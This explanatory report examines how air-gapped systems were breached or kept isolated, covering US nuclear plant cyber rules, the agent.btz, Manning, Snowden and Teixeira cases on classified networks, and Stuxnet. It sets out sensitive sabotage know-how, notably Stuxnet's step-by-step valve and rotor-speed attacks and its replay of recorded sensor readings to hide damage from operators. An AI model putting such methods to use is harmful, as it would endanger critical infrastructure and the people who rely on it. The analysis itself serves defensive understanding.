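| Route into the plant | Does an outward diode block it? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Worm on the office network | Yes | Firewall, patches |
| Modem or data line attached inside the plant | No | Inventory of connections, inspections |
| Update on a USB drive or laptop | No | Scanning, checks that nobody altered the file |
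| Equipment altered before delivery | No | Checks on suppliers, testing before use |
| Employee or contractor with access | No | Background checks, limits on what each person can do |

Files carried into the plant are the hardest of these to avoid, because a plant behind a diode can't download its updates. The NRC's draft guide calls for several different measures to ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has changed it in transit. But a scanner that looks for known malware can miss new malware, and a file can arrive as the supplier sent it and still be harmful if an intruder altered it at the supplier's office.

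A diode also prevents remote repairs, which owners value. A supplier in another country can still monitor a pump's readings and diagnose a fault, but someone at the plant has to fix it.

### Did the isolation hold?

The public evidence is encouraging but thin. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) reports that every operating US plant has fully implemented its cyber security plan. This is better evidence than an owner's assurance because NRC staff inspect the plants, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody has added a modem since the last inspection. The 2023 revision was partly a response to issues from inspections. The notice announcing it doesn't describe these issues, and some may have been disagreements about wording.

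In 2015 the NRC added a rule for reporting cyber attacks, and by June 2026 no operator had made a report under it. The NRC explains that operators used its older channels for safety and security events instead. The lack of reports under the rule is therefore a poor indication of how many incidents there were.

Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone (2015), in *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities*, doubted that nuclear air gaps were reliable. Their 18-month study for the London think tank Chatham House covered the industry worldwide. They found that the commercial benefits of connection had led a number of nuclear facilities to install virtual private networks, and that search engines could readily identify infrastructure components with such connections, according to Space War's *Risk of cyber attack on global nuclear facilities growing* (2015). They also warned that an intruder could cross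 a real air gap with only a flash drive, as IEMA's *Cyber attack a nuclear threat* reports.

The first finding is about erosion of the air gap and the second is about a breach of it, and they have different implications for the US rules. A facility with a private network link into its controls has no air gap around them, even if its managers believe it does. But a facility can have a link into its office network and still keep its controls isolated, so we can't infer from the number of facilities with links how many had exposed reactors. The flash drive is a danger even at a plant that follows the US guide perfectly.

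A case in India four years later shows the difference between a plant's office network and its controls. In early September 2019, India's computer emergency team noticed malware at the Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant, the country's largest. The public heard about it only in late October, through social media. The operator first said an attack on the plant's control system was "not possible", according to the Arms Control Association's *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant*. A day later it admitted the infection. The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* quotes an official who said the infected computer belonged to a user on an internet-connected administrative network, which was isolated from the critical internal network.

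Pukhraj Singh, a former Indian intelligence analyst who had alerted the authorities on 3 September, gave a more alarming account. He said the intruders had access at the level of a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions across a network, and had hit "extremely mission-critical targets". Control of that server would be very serious for the office network, but would not by itself give anyone a path to the reactors. One reactor had shut down the week before the news broke, prompting speculation about a connection. Samuel and Sharma (2019), in *Kudankulam*, describe the timing as coincidental.

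If the operator's account is right, separation worked at Kudankulam, and the infection reached the office but went no further. The operator's denial makes that account harder to trust. The plant later announced that its critical systems were "air-gapped and impossible to hack", according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019). This claim is too strong for any plant that accepts updates and contractors. Kudankulam is also outside the NRC's authority, so it is evidence about separation in general, not about how well the American rules work.

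### Why owners accepted isolation again

The most important condition was the NRC's control over licences. An owner can't legally run a reactor without a licence, and the 2009 rule required an approved cyber security plan to keep it. In other industries, federal assessors visited only companies that invited them, and could do little more than advise.

Because of this power, owners who objected to the burden of the rule still carried out their plans. In June 2014 the NEI (2014), whose members include every US nuclear operator, asked the NRC to narrow the rule. It complained that operators had to apply security controls to "hundreds to thousands of digital assets" and that this went beyond the rule's purpose of preventing radiological sabotage. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021) records that the agency refused seven years later. In the meantime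 it had worked with the industry on a quicker way to assess the devices.

The small number of plants also helped. An agency can read and approve about a hundred plans, but it would struggle to do the same for the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Inspections were also needed, because Davis-Besse's managers would have sincerely said, if asked, that their firewall blocked Slammer. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at operating plants full-time, and its staff can periodically examine the procedures behind a cyber plan.

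Plant owners' ability to pass the cost on to customers probably mattered less. A utility with regulated prices can usually recover approved security spending through electricity bills, which makes isolation easier to accept. But the rule also applied to American reactors whose owners sell power in competitive markets and may have to absorb the expense.

Nuclear plants also had less isolation to restore than most industrial sites. In its press release on Slammer, the NRC (2003) pointed out that its regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication". The later rules extended this arrangement to more of the plant, and owners could still get their production data.

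### Pressure to loosen the rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. The NRC's proposal of June 2026 would remove about 19 per cent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The agency says the remaining controls would focus on safety and security instead of general good practice, so the cut may not affect isolation. It estimates that the full proposal, which also covers guards and drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

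One part of the package would loosen an air-gap requirement. Safeguards information is sensitive but unclassified material about plant security, and current rules require operators to store and process it on standalone computers. The proposal would let staff view it from networked machines, with the files kept on a protected central system. The NRC's main reason is that standalone computers are a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors. It also argues that computer security has improved and that the current rule treats this material too much like classified information. The change would erode the air gap with official approval. It may be justified, but a mistake in the central system's software could then expose files that would have been out of reach on a standalone computer.

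A separate set of regulations for advanced reactors took effect in April 2026 and includes an alternative to the 2009 cyber rule, published in the eCFR as *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires "reasonable assurance" of protection, which the NRC treats as equivalent to the "high assurance" required by the 2009 rule. The two rules differ in what an operator has to protect. The new one concentrates on attacks that could cause a radiation dose above a set limit outside the site, or defeat physical security. An operator might reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover a display panel like the one at Davis-Besse. The June proposal would let applicants for new conventional reactors choose this rule as well.

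In the NRC's announcement, its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the changes by saying that the old regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money" and that plants would become easier to attack. The security proposal was apparently still not final in late October, when Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations since the president's order.

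Very small reactors put more pressure on isolation than any of this. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would create a licensing route for microreactors and permit remote monitoring and remote or autonomous operation. One licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. The commercial motive is strong because staff costs don't shrink with the reactor. If a 1,000-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant each needed ten operators, staff costs per unit of power would be 200 times as high at the smaller plant.

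Remote monitoring can work through a data diode, but remote operation needs an inbound connection for commands. The NRC can argue that less isolation is acceptable for reactors that qualify for this route, since they must have simple designs and could release only a little radiation. This argument is sensible for one reactor but weaker for a fleet, because an intruder who took over the shared control room could send commands to every site at once.

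The same proposal would change two of the conditions that made isolation enforceable at the older plants. It is designed for high-volume licensing, with many copies of a standard design across many sites, and would replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections.

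## US classified networks: a worm on a USB drive, leaks by insiders, and approved links

American nuclear operators isolate their reactors because a regulator can take away their licences. The US government needs no licence for its classified networks, which it owns and writes the rules for. It has a strong reason to keep them separate, because it would suffer much of the harm if an enemy read what is on them, but it can also waive its own rules. Since 2001 it has both kept the networks separate and waived rules that got in the way.

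### How the networks stay apart

The Defense Department has three main networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and reaches the public internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet (Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries material classified up to Secret, and JWICS (Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries Top Secret intelligence. They have roughly four million, 500,000 and 200,000 users respectively, by published estimates. Someone who needs several networks may have a separate computer for each and a switch that moves one keyboard and screen between them.

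Classified networks are physically separate at the desk but not over long distances. In the early 1980s, planners considered either giving classified traffic its own lines or encrypting it and sending it over shared ones. Today's networks rely heavily on encryption because their traffic crosses a shared worldwide system of landlines, radio and satellite links, and foreign governments can easily intercept the radio and satellite signals. A device at each end encrypts data before it leaves the protected site and decrypts it on arrival. According to *Secret IP*, an official description of the SIPRNet service, customers had to supply these devices. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates the long-distance links, later offered devices at its own end. Intelligence Community News' *DISA modernizes SIPRNet delivery* adds that the same upgrade made it quicker to connect new partners.

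These networks share lines with others, so they have no air gap in the strict sense, though news reports often call them air-gapped. Encryption is still a strong barrier. An eavesdropper on the shared line gets only scrambled data, and the device at the far end rejects traffic that lacks the right key. But encryption depends on keys and settings as well as cables, and it doesn't restrict what people plug into the computers behind it.

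SIPRNet also has deliberate connections to other networks. *Secret IP* describes a gateway that lets users exchange secret-level information with other federal departments, intelligence agencies and allies.

### The agent.btz infection of 2008

In October 2008 an analyst at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, noticed unexplained signals coming from inside the military's classified network. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that they came from a malicious program trying to contact a controlling computer for instructions on which files to steal. The program, which a Finnish security company had named agent.btz, had infected both of the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS. It copied itself from an infected computer to any USB drive that someone plugged in, and from that drive to the next computer.

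Officials agree that a person carried the worm in on a removable drive, but they disagree about where this happened and how the drive was infected. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, made the incident public two years later. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, he added that someone had been using the drive to move data from unclassified to classified networks. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Nakashima's sources pointed to Afghanistan, which had the most infections. They thought it likely that someone had used a drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine.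 Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection. Lynn's account is more definite than the published investigation supports, though he may have had evidence that remains secret.

In an interview published by WUSF (2006), Keith Kluwe, a former corporal and military journalist, said that flash drives had been "very, very common" at Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan. He used them to move stories and photographs between computers. Some of his colleagues had to keep separate drives for the classified and unclassified networks. An ordinary USB port accepts either drive, so this rule depended on people remembering which was which.

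In April 2006, a teenager in the bazaar outside Bagram sold a reporter a portable drive for $40. It held scores of documents marked Secret and the names and photographs of Afghan informants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sensitive U.S. military data turns up in Afghan bazaar* (2006). Officials tried to buy up the remaining drives, but the Los Angeles Times soon found more on sale. Two years later, the military's use of portable drives also let malware into its networks.

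### Was it a serious attack?

Lynn called the infection the most significant breach of US military computers ever, but some of the people who cleaned it up thought it was less serious. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm whose risk the security company Symantec had rated "Very Low". One officer told him that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that its origin was never clear. Lynn replied that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but agreed that it was not a very capable threat. Some of Nakashima's sources were certain that its makers had aimed it at the Defense Department, while others thought Russian criminals might have written it to collect anything they could sell.

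This dispute has limited bearing on the question of isolation. If the worm was crude and had no particular target, the networks look weaker, because ordinary malware reached the Top Secret one. Lynn made much the same point when Shachtman pressed him.

Although agent.btz got into the classified networks, their isolation seems to have stopped it from sending secrets out. Officials told Nakashima that they found no sign that it had ever contacted its controller or delivered a secret document. Shachtman offers a plausible reason: SIPRNet and JWICS had only "the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. Lynn warned that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", but the code is not known to have done this. We can't be sure that no secrets got out, since a drive that carries malware in could also carry files out.

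### The clean-up and the USB ban

The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. NSA analysts realised that they could answer the malware's signals with an order to shut itself down. They trucked a server to another agency's office to check that the remedy would not disturb software that commanders were using in battle. The remedy worked, but staff still had to take infected computers off the network, clean them and reformat their disks, while another NSA unit searched foreign networks for new versions.

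The rate of new infections fell in early 2009, but the whole effort took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman. Poor records were part of the problem. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how staff had configured them, and still had no answer after more than a month. Lynn counted some seven million military devices on 15,000 networks. The military did not know exactly what it was protecting, much like the factory owners who wrongly assured federal assessors that their plants had no outside links.

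In November 2008 the Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected, because many relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports after an operation. The department partially lifted the ban in February 2010. By then it had added other security measures, and it allowed only limited use of government-owned drives.

Infections declined while the ban was in force, but staff were also cleaning machines and installing better detection tools, so we can't tell how much the ban contributed. The ban's reversal, even after the military's worst breach, is clearer evidence of how much people depended on the drives.

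### Wider sharing after 2001

During the same period, the government was giving more people access to more of the material on its classified networks. The 9/11 Commission concluded that agencies had failed to share what they knew, and it urged them to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". Departments responded by letting other agencies search more of their files. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, so a junior soldier in Iraq could read embassy reports from countries that had nothing to do with the war.

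This increased the risk of a leak without changing any boundary. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking files in a given year. With 5,000 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5 per cent a year. With 500,000 users, it is about 39 per cent. The reforms gave more people access and also let each person open more files, which increased the damage a single leak could do.

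Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 documents to the publisher WikiLeaks in 2010, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had legitimate access to SIPRNet and copied many of the files onto rewritable CDs. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out that the military had supposedly cracked down on removable media in 2008 because of agent.btz, yet such media were again the suspected route. Manning's computer could still write discs, which her unit needed for its work. Witnesses at her pretrial hearing also described soldiers who kept music, films and games on the classified machines. The rules did not permit this, but nobody enforced them.

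Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took a large collection of the agency's files to Hong Kong in 2013. The NSA generally prohibited thumb drives but made exceptions for people who needed them, and system administrators like Snowden often needed them. Moving files is part of an administrator's job, so copying large amounts of data looked less suspicious than it would have from an analyst.

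### Reforms after the leaks

The government tightened several controls after Manning's arrest. The State Department cut SIPRNet users off from its cable database. The Defense Department introduced smart cards for SIPRNet logins, which made it easier to trace activity to individuals, and disabled the ability to write to removable media on most SIPRNet computers. Officials told the Senate in March 2011 that about 12 per cent of the machines kept this ability for operational reasons. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

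These measures did not stop Snowden, and the NSA then announced that it would require two people when an administrator handled certain sensitive data. It also planned to cut the number of administrators by 90 per cent. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that the NSA had not fully carried out either reform. Requiring a second person can nearly double the labour for a task, and having fewer administrators slows repairs.

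Restrictions on drives and discs do not stop people from taking information out on paper. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, worked on computer systems at an intelligence unit and posted classified material on the chat platform Discord until his arrest in 2023. He first typed out what he had read and later photographed printed documents. Supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his job, but some failed to report it properly. No network barrier could have prevented the leak, because he took the information out in his memory, his notes and printed documents.

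### How a cross-domain solution works

Cross-domain solutions are approved filters that let people move data between networks of different classification. Designs vary, but a typical transfer from a secret network to an unclassified one goes roughly as follows.

1. The sender submits a file and states its classification. The device checks that this person may send this kind of file to this destination.
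2. The device ends the network connection on the secret side. Software on that side can pass the file only to a filter, and cannot communicate directly with the other network.
3. The filter rejects any type of file that is not on a list of permitted types.
4. It checks the file's internal structure. Some devices then build a fresh copy from the parts they recognise, which removes hidden text and embedded programs.
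5. It searches for classification markings and for words that suggest secret content. If the message has a fixed format, such as an aircraft's position report, it can check that each field contains only a permitted value.
6. A trained person reviews the file if the automatic checks can't settle the matter.
7. The device sends the approved copy to the other network and records the transfer.

Transfers in the other direction, from an unclassified network to a classified one, need different checks. The files usually contain no secrets, so the filter mainly looks for malware. If the drive that brought in agent.btz was carrying routine data to a classified network, a device like this could have transferred the data instead, with a better chance of catching the worm. This partly supports Byres, the controls engineer who argued that a managed link is safer than unmonitored drives.

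The filter can detect a document marked Secret but may miss an ordinary-looking sentence that reveals the date of an operation. Position reports are much easier to check than free text, because a valid report can contain only a few things.

A command that wants a cross-domain link has to show an operational need. The NSA's cross-domain office tests devices and keeps a list of acceptable ones, and a panel from across the Defense Department weighs the risk of each connection. The command can't decide alone because a bad link at one base could expose everyone on SIPRNet.

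### Why demand for links grew

The wars after 2001 brought many more partners. The United States set up a network in 2005 for allies sharing signals intelligence on Afghanistan, another in 2007 for counter-terrorism in the Pacific, and a third around 2008 for a coalition that included Singapore. Each had a different list of permitted readers, so an officer who worked with several coalitions might have to move the same report several times. The number of possible links grows faster than the number of networks, from 6 pairs with four networks to 45 with ten. Few of those pairs need a direct link, but each new network gives somebody a reason to ask for one. More recently, commercial cloud services and AI models on classified networks have added another reason to ask for links.

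The Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules for network connections, *CJCSI 6211.02D* (2012), added guidance on how to prioritise cross-domain requests, which suggests that commands wanted more links than officials could readily provide. The document also updated the guidance on "backside connections", in which an organisation already on the network connects another unit, a partner or a contractor. These resemble the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, since the network's owner may know much less about the systems at the far end than about its own.

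In 2018 the NSA began Raise the Bar, an effort to strengthen cross-domain devices. Under it, devices should have hardware that enforces the direction of data flow and several independent filters that data cannot bypass. If one filter misses 1 harmful file in 100, adding a second equally good one reduces the misses to 1 in 10,000, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of the same software would probably miss the same files, so the second would add almost nothing.

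### The unsecured line in the defense secretary's office

In April 2025 reporters learned of a Pentagon connection unrelated to these approved devices. Scripps News' *Hegseth had an unsecured internet line set up in his office*, citing the Associated Press, reported that the line bypassed the Pentagon's security protocols. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly used it to run Signal, an encrypted commercial messaging app, on a personal computer. ABC News' *Hegseth used Signal app connected to 'dirty line' on personal computer* (2025) explains that these commercial connections, known as dirty lines, reach websites that are unavailable on the department's own networks. CBS News' *Hegseth's Pentagon office set up system so he could access Signal messages* described a different arrangement, a monitor that gave him remote access to messages on his personal phone.

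In December 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that officials had installed a system that let Hegseth see and operate his phone from inside his secure suite while the phone stayed outside, according to Fox News' *Pentagon defends Secretary Pete Hegseth over 'endangered mission'*. This is closer to the CBS version, although a separate commercial line may also have existed. With the phone outside, its microphone and camera could not record what happened in the room, but the system let someone reading classified material use an unclassified messaging app.

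The inspector general's main concern was a Signal group chat about air strikes in Yemen. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that US Central Command had emailed Hegseth Secret-level details of the operation on the evening of 14 March. At 11:44 the next morning, about two hours before the strikes began, he sent some of the same information to the chat, including the number of manned aircraft and their strike times. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added.

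Hegseth told the inspector general that he had the authority to declassify information and had written an "unclassified summary". The inspector general agreed that he had this authority, but concluded that he had broken a department rule against using personal devices and unapproved apps for nonpublic information, and that this could have endangered US personnel and the mission. Investigators could not recover the whole chat from his phone because some messages had been deleted automatically.

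The evidence does not connect the office system with the Yemen messages. Hegseth sent them from his personal phone on a Saturday and followed the strikes from a secure room at his home. None of these accounts describes a cable between the unsecured line and a classified network. SIPRNet stayed as isolated as before, and a person who had read its contents passed some of them on.

Other Pentagon offices have also used dirty lines, according to Newser's *Hegseth Had Dirty Internet Line Added to His Office for Signal*, and the Joint Chiefs' 2012 instruction already contained guidance on waivers for commercial internet connections. A companion report by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) summarised seven earlier reviews, from 2021 to 2024, of staff using unapproved messaging apps. It recommended better training for senior officials. Training helps people who don't know the rules, but it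 does little to change the behaviour of those who know them and find the approved systems too slow.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

Agent.btz may have reached the classified networks by luck, but some malware is designed to reach isolated computers. The Slovak security company ESET reviewed the known examples in 2021 and found 17 toolkits over 15 years. It counted only those whose parts work together to pass data covertly between an attacker and an air-gapped network. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers. Academic researchers have shown that a computer can also leak data through sound, heat, light or stray radio signals, but none of the toolkits relied on these methods.

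Researchers discovered four of the 17 toolkits in 2020, which SecurityWeek takes as proof that attackers had become more interested in isolated systems. This is possible, but researchers can discover a toolkit long after attackers first used it, and defenders may have been looking harder.

ESET described another case in 2024. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a group that ESET calls GoldenJackal also used USB drives, and stole information from air-gapped government systems in Europe on at least three occasions. This malware got data out, which no one has established that agent.btz did. A drive that staff carry back and forth can serve as a slow two-way link, carrying instructions in on one trip and stolen files out on another.

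According to these findings, malware that crosses an air gap usually travels on a drive, but nobody has counted the drives people carry across, so the share that lead to a breach is unknown. ESET could also include only toolkits that somebody had found and made public, and an attack that used radio signals might leave no drive for investigators to examine. The complete absence of exotic methods is therefore weaker evidence that attackers don't use them than it seems, though attackers have little reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works.

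### What eroded and what lasted

Nobody appears to have connected SIPRNet or JWICS directly to the open internet for convenience, as many factory owners did with their control systems. The networks are still separate after decades of war, budget pressure and demands to share information. The failures came through channels that people needed for their work, and in most cases a rule already covered those channels.

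| Case | What crossed | Conduit | Rule on paper | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent.btz, 2008 | Malware, inwards | USB drive | Separate drives for each network | Someone probably used one drive on both sides |
| Manning, 2010 | Files, outwards | CDs | Restrictions on removable media | Computers could still write discs |
| Snowden, 2013 | Files, outwards | Portable storage | General ban on thumb drives | Exceptions for staff who needed them |
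| Teixeira, 2023 | Text and documents, outwards | Notes, paper, photographs | Duty to report suspicious behaviour | Supervisors did not report it properly |
| Signal chat, 2025 | Strike details, outwards | Personal phone | Ban on personal devices and unapproved apps | The secretary used both anyway |

Most publicly known compromises of JWICS involve people who had permission to use it, but this does not prove that outsiders rarely get in. The public record is incomplete because the government can keep breaches of classified networks secret. The pattern is unsurprising, since leaks to the press are hard to hide, while a spy's quiet copying of files may never become public.

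The classified networks have stayed separate from the internet, but thousands of local decisions have added ways to move data across the gap. The difference may come down to who makes each decision. The whole department would decide whether to connect SIPRNet to the internet, and it would both gain the convenience and bear the loss. An officer who plugs in a drive saves an hour, while nearly all the risk falls on other people. The same is true of a unit that asks for an exception or a senior official who wants to see his messages.

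If this is right, controls that take the choice away from individuals should work better than rules that rely on people to follow them. The evidence for this is modest. When the department disabled disc writing on most SIPRNet computers, it closed off Manning's method on those machines. The rule about separate drives had depended on everyone following it every day. But the department left disc writing enabled on the other 12 per cent of machines because their users needed it for their work.

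## Stuxnet: damaging machines that had no internet connection

Stuxnet, unlike agent.btz, was malware that reached its target by design. It altered the industrial control system at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. It stressed the plant's machines until some broke, while hiding the cause from the operators. Researchers discovered it in 2010, at least three years after its makers had finished a first version.

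Journalists and most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* summarises a New York Times article that described a joint project and reported that Israel had tested the malware at its Dimona nuclear site, on centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's. In June 2012, David Sanger described the operation, code-named Olympic Games, more fully in the same newspaper. He relied on interviews with American, Israeli and European officials who had reportedly taken part, according to *Olympische Spiele*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org. The attribution is well supported, but it comes from leaks rather than any official account.

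### Centrifuges that often broke

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a very fast rotor to separate the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need from the heavier kind. The most detailed study of the attack on Natanz is by Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant whose team analysed Stuxnet's code in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces Iran's IR-1 centrifuge to a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, but could build centrifuges faster than they broke.

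Engineers at Natanz joined 164 centrifuges into a cascade of 15 stages, with pipes carrying gas from each stage to its neighbours. A protection system monitored each centrifuge for vibration and closed the valves around any that vibrated too much, so that staff could replace it while the others kept running. If the system shut off several centrifuges in one stage, the gas pressure in the rest of that stage rose, and an exhaust valve opened to release it.

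Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this system. But it also got staff used to seeing failed centrifuges on their screens, so a saboteur who broke a few more each month could expect them to assume the machines were faulty.

### The pressure attack and the speed attack

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the rotors, and most accounts describe only the later and simpler one. The earlier version manipulated gas pressure. Someone submitted a sample of it to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service, in 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it for six years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates the use of this version to late 2007, when Iran was starting up its first group of 18 cascades. The code attacked six of those cascades.

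Langner reconstructs the pressure attack as follows.

1. The code infected a Siemens controller that ran the valves and pressure sensors for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. It did so only if the controller's configuration matched the one its makers expected.
2. It placed itself between the controller's normal program and the equipment, and passed signals through unchanged until a rare combination of conditions occurred in the plant.
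3. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, both to the operators' screens and to the automatic alarms.
4. It closed the valves at both ends of each cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose.
5. It kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors so that high pressure registered as normal.
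6. It monitored the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, and stopped before the damage became catastrophic.

If the attack had continued, the gas could have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Langner infers that the makers wanted to strain the rotors so they would fail early, perhaps weeks after the attack ended.

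In 2009 the attackers switched to manipulating rotor speed. About once a month, the new code took over the smaller controllers that set the speed of each cascade. In one run, it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. Centrifugal force grows with the square of the speed, so running about a third faster raised the load on the rotor by about 80 per cent. In the next run, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop, at 120 revolutions per minute, and brought them back up over 50 minutes. An IR-1 rotor vibrates when it passes through certain critical speeds and can break each time.

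| | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| First known | 2007 | 2009 |
| Centrifuges per infected controller | Up to 984 | 164 |
| What the screens would show | A recording of normal readings | The last speeds stored before the attack |
| How the malware travelled | Someone had to carry it to an engineer's computer | It copied itself over local networks and USB drives |
| When researchers recognised it | 2013 | 2010 |

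Only the pressure attack used the famous replay of old readings. The speed attack was disguised more crudely: it suspended the controller's normal program, so the stored speeds stopped updating. Langner thinks staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

### How the malware reached Natanz

The early version could not spread by itself. Someone had to install it on an engineer's laptop, or supply a USB drive with an infected configuration file for an engineer to open in Siemens' software. The 2009 version could copy itself, including to computers without that software. It exploited several Windows flaws then unknown to Microsoft and used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost their direct access to authorised staff, or that outside firms they could not reach directly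 had installed the speed controls.

In his account, contractors carried the malware across the gap. A plant like Natanz depends on outside engineers who know one kind of equipment well but may be careless about security. The attackers infected their laptops and drives and waited for them to go to work. Guards let the contractors in because they were supposed to be there, and they connected their computers directly to the most critical systems. The attack didn't require the contractors to have malicious intent, and they probably had no idea what they were carrying.

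Evidence from the malware supports this account. Each copy of the later version kept a record of the computers it had passed through. The security company Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected in waves between June 2009 and May 2010. Kaspersky Lab, another security company, named the five in 2014, and most of them worked in industrial automation. The worm infected one of the five within hours of the code's completion, which left little time for anyone to deliver a drive. The attackers may therefore have reached that company over the internet and needed removable media only for the last step into the plant. The records do not show which laptop or drive took the worm into Natanz.

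Infected drives can also reach many workplaces without any such planning. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for control systems, describes an employee of a nuclear organisation who copied slides from an instructor's USB drive at an industry event in or before 2010. The drive carried Mariposa, a common criminal program, which spread to more than 100 computers on the office network when the employee returned to work but did not affect the control systems. Other people from the nuclear industry had used the same drive, and the instructor declined to give the team a list of attendees.

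Stuxnet later spread far beyond Iran in much the same way. Langner thinks that contractors took the worm to their other clients, whose own contractors carried it further, and that it crossed continents through private connections between company networks. It never tried random internet addresses. In a popular story, a programming error let the worm escape when an engineer's laptop caught it from an infected controller at Natanz. Langner calls this impossible because a controller held only the attack code, not the part that infects computers. By November 2010 Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, according to a senator's statement in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Security--2010* (2011). ICS-CERT found it on every engineering workstation at one manufacturing plant it visited.

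### Did a Dutch agent carry the first version?

Two news reports give accounts of who took the early version into Natanz. The first, which Yahoo News published in 2019 and Slashdot's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the US-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* quotes, described an Iranian engineer whom the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. He supplied information about the plant and then helped get the malware inside.

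In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a different man. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) summarises the newspaper's claim that Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, joined the AIVD as an agent in 2005 and installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* adds that he was married to an Iranian woman and worked for a company that serviced Iran's oil and gas industry. Huib Modderkolk, who wrote the Volkskrant article, also co-wrote the 2019 report, so the new account is better read as a correction of the old one than as independent confirmation.

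It is also unclear how the malware got in. In one version, van Sabben installed it on a water pump. In IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet*, Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, says only that the courier was "possibly" van Sabben and mentions a USB stick as another option. The pump version is hard to reconcile with Langner's analysis, because code in a controller on the pump could not have spread to the engineers' computers. A laptop or drive that came with the pump would fit much better.

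Nobody has established how much the courier, van Sabben, knew. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) relays the newspaper's conclusion that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. The Dutch government reportedly did not know what he had done. The news led to a debate in the Netherlands about whether the intelligence services had properly informed ministers and parliament, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation*.

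The code shows that the early version needed a person to deliver it, but his name, his method and how much he knew are reported only by journalists' sources. Their accounts describe events in 2007, so they don't conflict with the evidence that the later version started spreading from five companies.

### What the air gap cost the attackers

The attackers had no live connection to the controllers, so they could not watch the pressure rise and adjust a valve. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, called Stuxnet "fire-and-forget" malware. Its makers had to make decisions in advance, such as which controllers to infect, when to start, what the operators should see and when to stop. That is why so much of the pressure attack consisted of checks on its surroundings.

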